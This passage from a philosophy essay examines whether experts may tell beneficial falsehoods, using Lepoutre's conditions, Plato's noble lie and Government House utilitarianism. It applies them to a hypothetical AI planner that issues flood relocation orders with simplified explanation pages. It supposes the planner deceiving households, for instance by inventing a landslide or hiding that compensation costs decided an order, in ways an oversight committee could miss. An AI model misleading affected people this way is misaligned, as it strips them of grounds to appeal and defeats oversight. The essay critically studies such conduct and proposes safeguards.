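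The falsehoods he defends are inaccurate accounts that experts deliberately give in place of an available, more accurate one because they expect the public to end up better informed. These accounts can simplify a subject, exaggerate its important features, or make it familiar.

The ozone "hole" did all three. In the 1980s, scientists found that the ozone above Antarctica had become dangerously thin. An important paper changed "hole" in its title to "decrease" after a referee objected. NASA's famous satellite picture used a single colour for each wide band of measurements, which made the thinning appear to have a sharp edge. But most people could understand a hole in a shield, and the image helped them grasp a real threat. Lepoutre argues that the image helps even people who take the hole literally. They have one false belief, but they also learn that the shield has a critical weakness.

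He makes a similar case for hiding disagreement. If most members of a climate panel estimate roughly the same rise in sea level, a member with a very different figure may let the majority's estimate stand as the panel's position. Many people wrongly think that disagreement is a sign of bad science, so hiding it may lead them to believe, correctly, that the evidence is strong.

Lepoutre sets three conditions:

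- The falsehood must be likely to improve people's understanding by more than it damages it.
- There must be no honest way to achieve the same improvement. This is more likely when the subject is complex, the public knows little about it, the issue is urgent, and other influential speakers are spreading confusion.
- Experts must not be the only judges of whether they have met the other conditions. Panels should be diverse, and a committee of advisers or trained citizens could compare their public statements with their findings and expose abuses.

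Lepoutre accepts that these falsehoods are often deceptive and bypass people's own scrutiny, but he thinks they damage autonomy less than most deception does because they help people pursue their own aims. For example, someone who wants to protect the environment and someone who wants an industrial solution both need to know that the climate is changing.

He also accepts that people who discover the deception may lose trust in scientists, but points out that open disagreement can damage trust too. Trust in science remains fairly high even though panels have long hidden disagreement, and he treats this as tentative evidence that hiding it does limited damage. This evidence seems weak, since many people may never have heard that panels do this.

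### The noble lie and Government House

Plato's noble lie, in the *Republic*, is meant instead to make people loyal to their city and content with their rank. Socrates proposes to tell the citizens of an ideal city that they were all born from the earth and are therefore siblings. In the story, a god mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and iron or bronze into the farmers and craftsmen.

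Believing in the ozone hole leaves people with a better understanding of the atmosphere, whereas believing Plato's myth of the metals leaves them with a worse understanding of why they should obey. Socrates hopes the rulers will believe the myth too, but then nobody would be left to correct it.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on everyone's happiness, might sometimes have to keep their theory to themselves and let other people live by simpler rules. Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors, because a small elite knows the real reasons for rules that everyone else follows for other reasons. Williams hoped for a society whose ethical institutions do not depend on its members misunderstanding how they work. He also held that people's acceptance of a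 justification does not count if the power being justified produced that acceptance.

The valley differs somewhat from Government House because the planner's reasoning is public, but publication makes little practical difference if nobody can understand it. One way to apply Williams's concern is to ask what would happen if people learned what their pages had left out. Hardly any household would object if it learned that a paragraph about erosion had simplified the physics. But if the 50 households with risk pages learned that they had to move because their homes were cheap, many would appeal, so the government would be relying on their misunderstanding.

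### A superhuman explainer

Lepoutre's conditions are meant for scientists who communicate with the public in difficult circumstances. The planner would always be explaining a complex subject to people who know too little about it, so an exception meant for difficult circumstances could become permanent. However, the planner should have much better honest alternatives than a scientist does. It could talk to each household for hours, try another explanation when the first one failed, and answer a misleading broadcast within minutes. It therefore seems unlikely that it would often need to deceive people.

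Someone would also have to judge which truths matter most. Lepoutre wants experts to judge this by the audience's values. A strict vegetarian needs to know that a medicine contains gelatin, for example, but other patients may not care. The planner might know the couple's values very well, but the couple could not easily tell whether it had used their values or the government's.

Oversight would probably be the hardest condition to meet. The members of Lepoutre's committee can learn to read a panel's findings, so they can compare the panel's statements with them. If the planner's findings are incomprehensible, the committee can check the planner's pages only against measurable facts and the planner's behaviour. It might catch a false statement about the river bank this way, but it could miss one about the planner's most difficult reasons.

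The household also has less freedom than Lepoutre's audience. People who learn about climate change can decide for themselves what to do about it, but the household has to obey an order and can decide only whether to challenge it. A falsehood that made a good appeal look hopeless would undermine that decision. Lepoutre suggests that people might agree afterwards that experts were right to deceive them for the sake of their understanding, but a family that had lost its home would be much less likely to agree.

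### How faithful the page would have to be

Anyone who thinks a simplified page can justify an order needs a standard for how faithful the page must be to the full reasoning. The table gives five candidates, each with an argument for it and a case it gets wrong.

| Standard | Argument for it | Case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict: readers judge the order as they would if they had the full account | Each person's own judgement decides what matters | An invented landslide persuades a household that would also have accepted the real flood risk |
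| No hidden contestable ground: the page includes every ground that readers could reasonably dispute | People cannot challenge a ground they do not know about | The page lists compensation costs among twenty factors, without revealing that they decided the matter |
| Open marking: the page discloses that it is simplified | Openness removes the pretence that makes a falsehood deceptive | The risk page carries a notice that it is simplified |
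| Expansion on demand: readers can ask for the reasoning behind any statement | Readers can pursue whatever matters to them | Readers of the risk page never think to ask about compensation |
| Agreement across audiences: different readers' pages do not contradict one another | Neighbours can compare their treatment | All 200 pages leave out compensation costs |

The same-verdict standard resembles a view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a law is justified if people would accept it under suitable idealization. It therefore shares the familiar problem that a couple who could read the full account might no longer be the same people. The standard also ignores how people will later act on their beliefs. The household that believes the landslide explanation might vote for landslide defences and be no better able to judge its next flood order.

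The rule against hidden contestable grounds is the most direct answer to the sceptic. If the page includes everything the couple could reasonably dispute, the omitted reasons give them no further basis for objecting. To deal with the case in the table, the page would also have to show how much each ground mattered, for instance that the couple could have stayed if compensating them for their home had cost more than £190,000. The rule needs a limit, because a determined reader could dispute every rainfall measurement. The *Montgomery* test of what a reasonable person would consider significant could provide one.

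Open marking would forbid some falsehoods that Lepoutre thinks do good, because those falsehoods work only if people believe them. It would also permit almost anything unless the notice describes what is missing. A notice that mentioned compensation costs would already reveal most of what the risk page hides.

The government can expand an explanation on demand only if it has kept a fuller record. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded, and that a record alone does not create a right to contest anything. The government could also rewrite an awkward record after a household asked about it. Abiri recommends a single public register for AI rules and reasons, with stable versions and a log of changes, which would make such rewriting easier to spot.

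Agreement across audiences is easy to test but works best alongside the other standards. The risk page in each of the last three rows would violate a ban on hidden contestable grounds, and a household that asked for evidence of a landslide would find none in the record.

None of these standards helps when nobody can express a reason in human terms. The government could at most admit that part of the reason for its order is something it cannot explain to anyone. The couple could at least assess that admission. They might accept the order because the planner's forecasts had an excellent record, or object that nobody should lose a home for a reason no person can understand. If they accepted it, they would be trusting the planner on that point, and the sceptic would be right that nobody had justified that part of the order to them.
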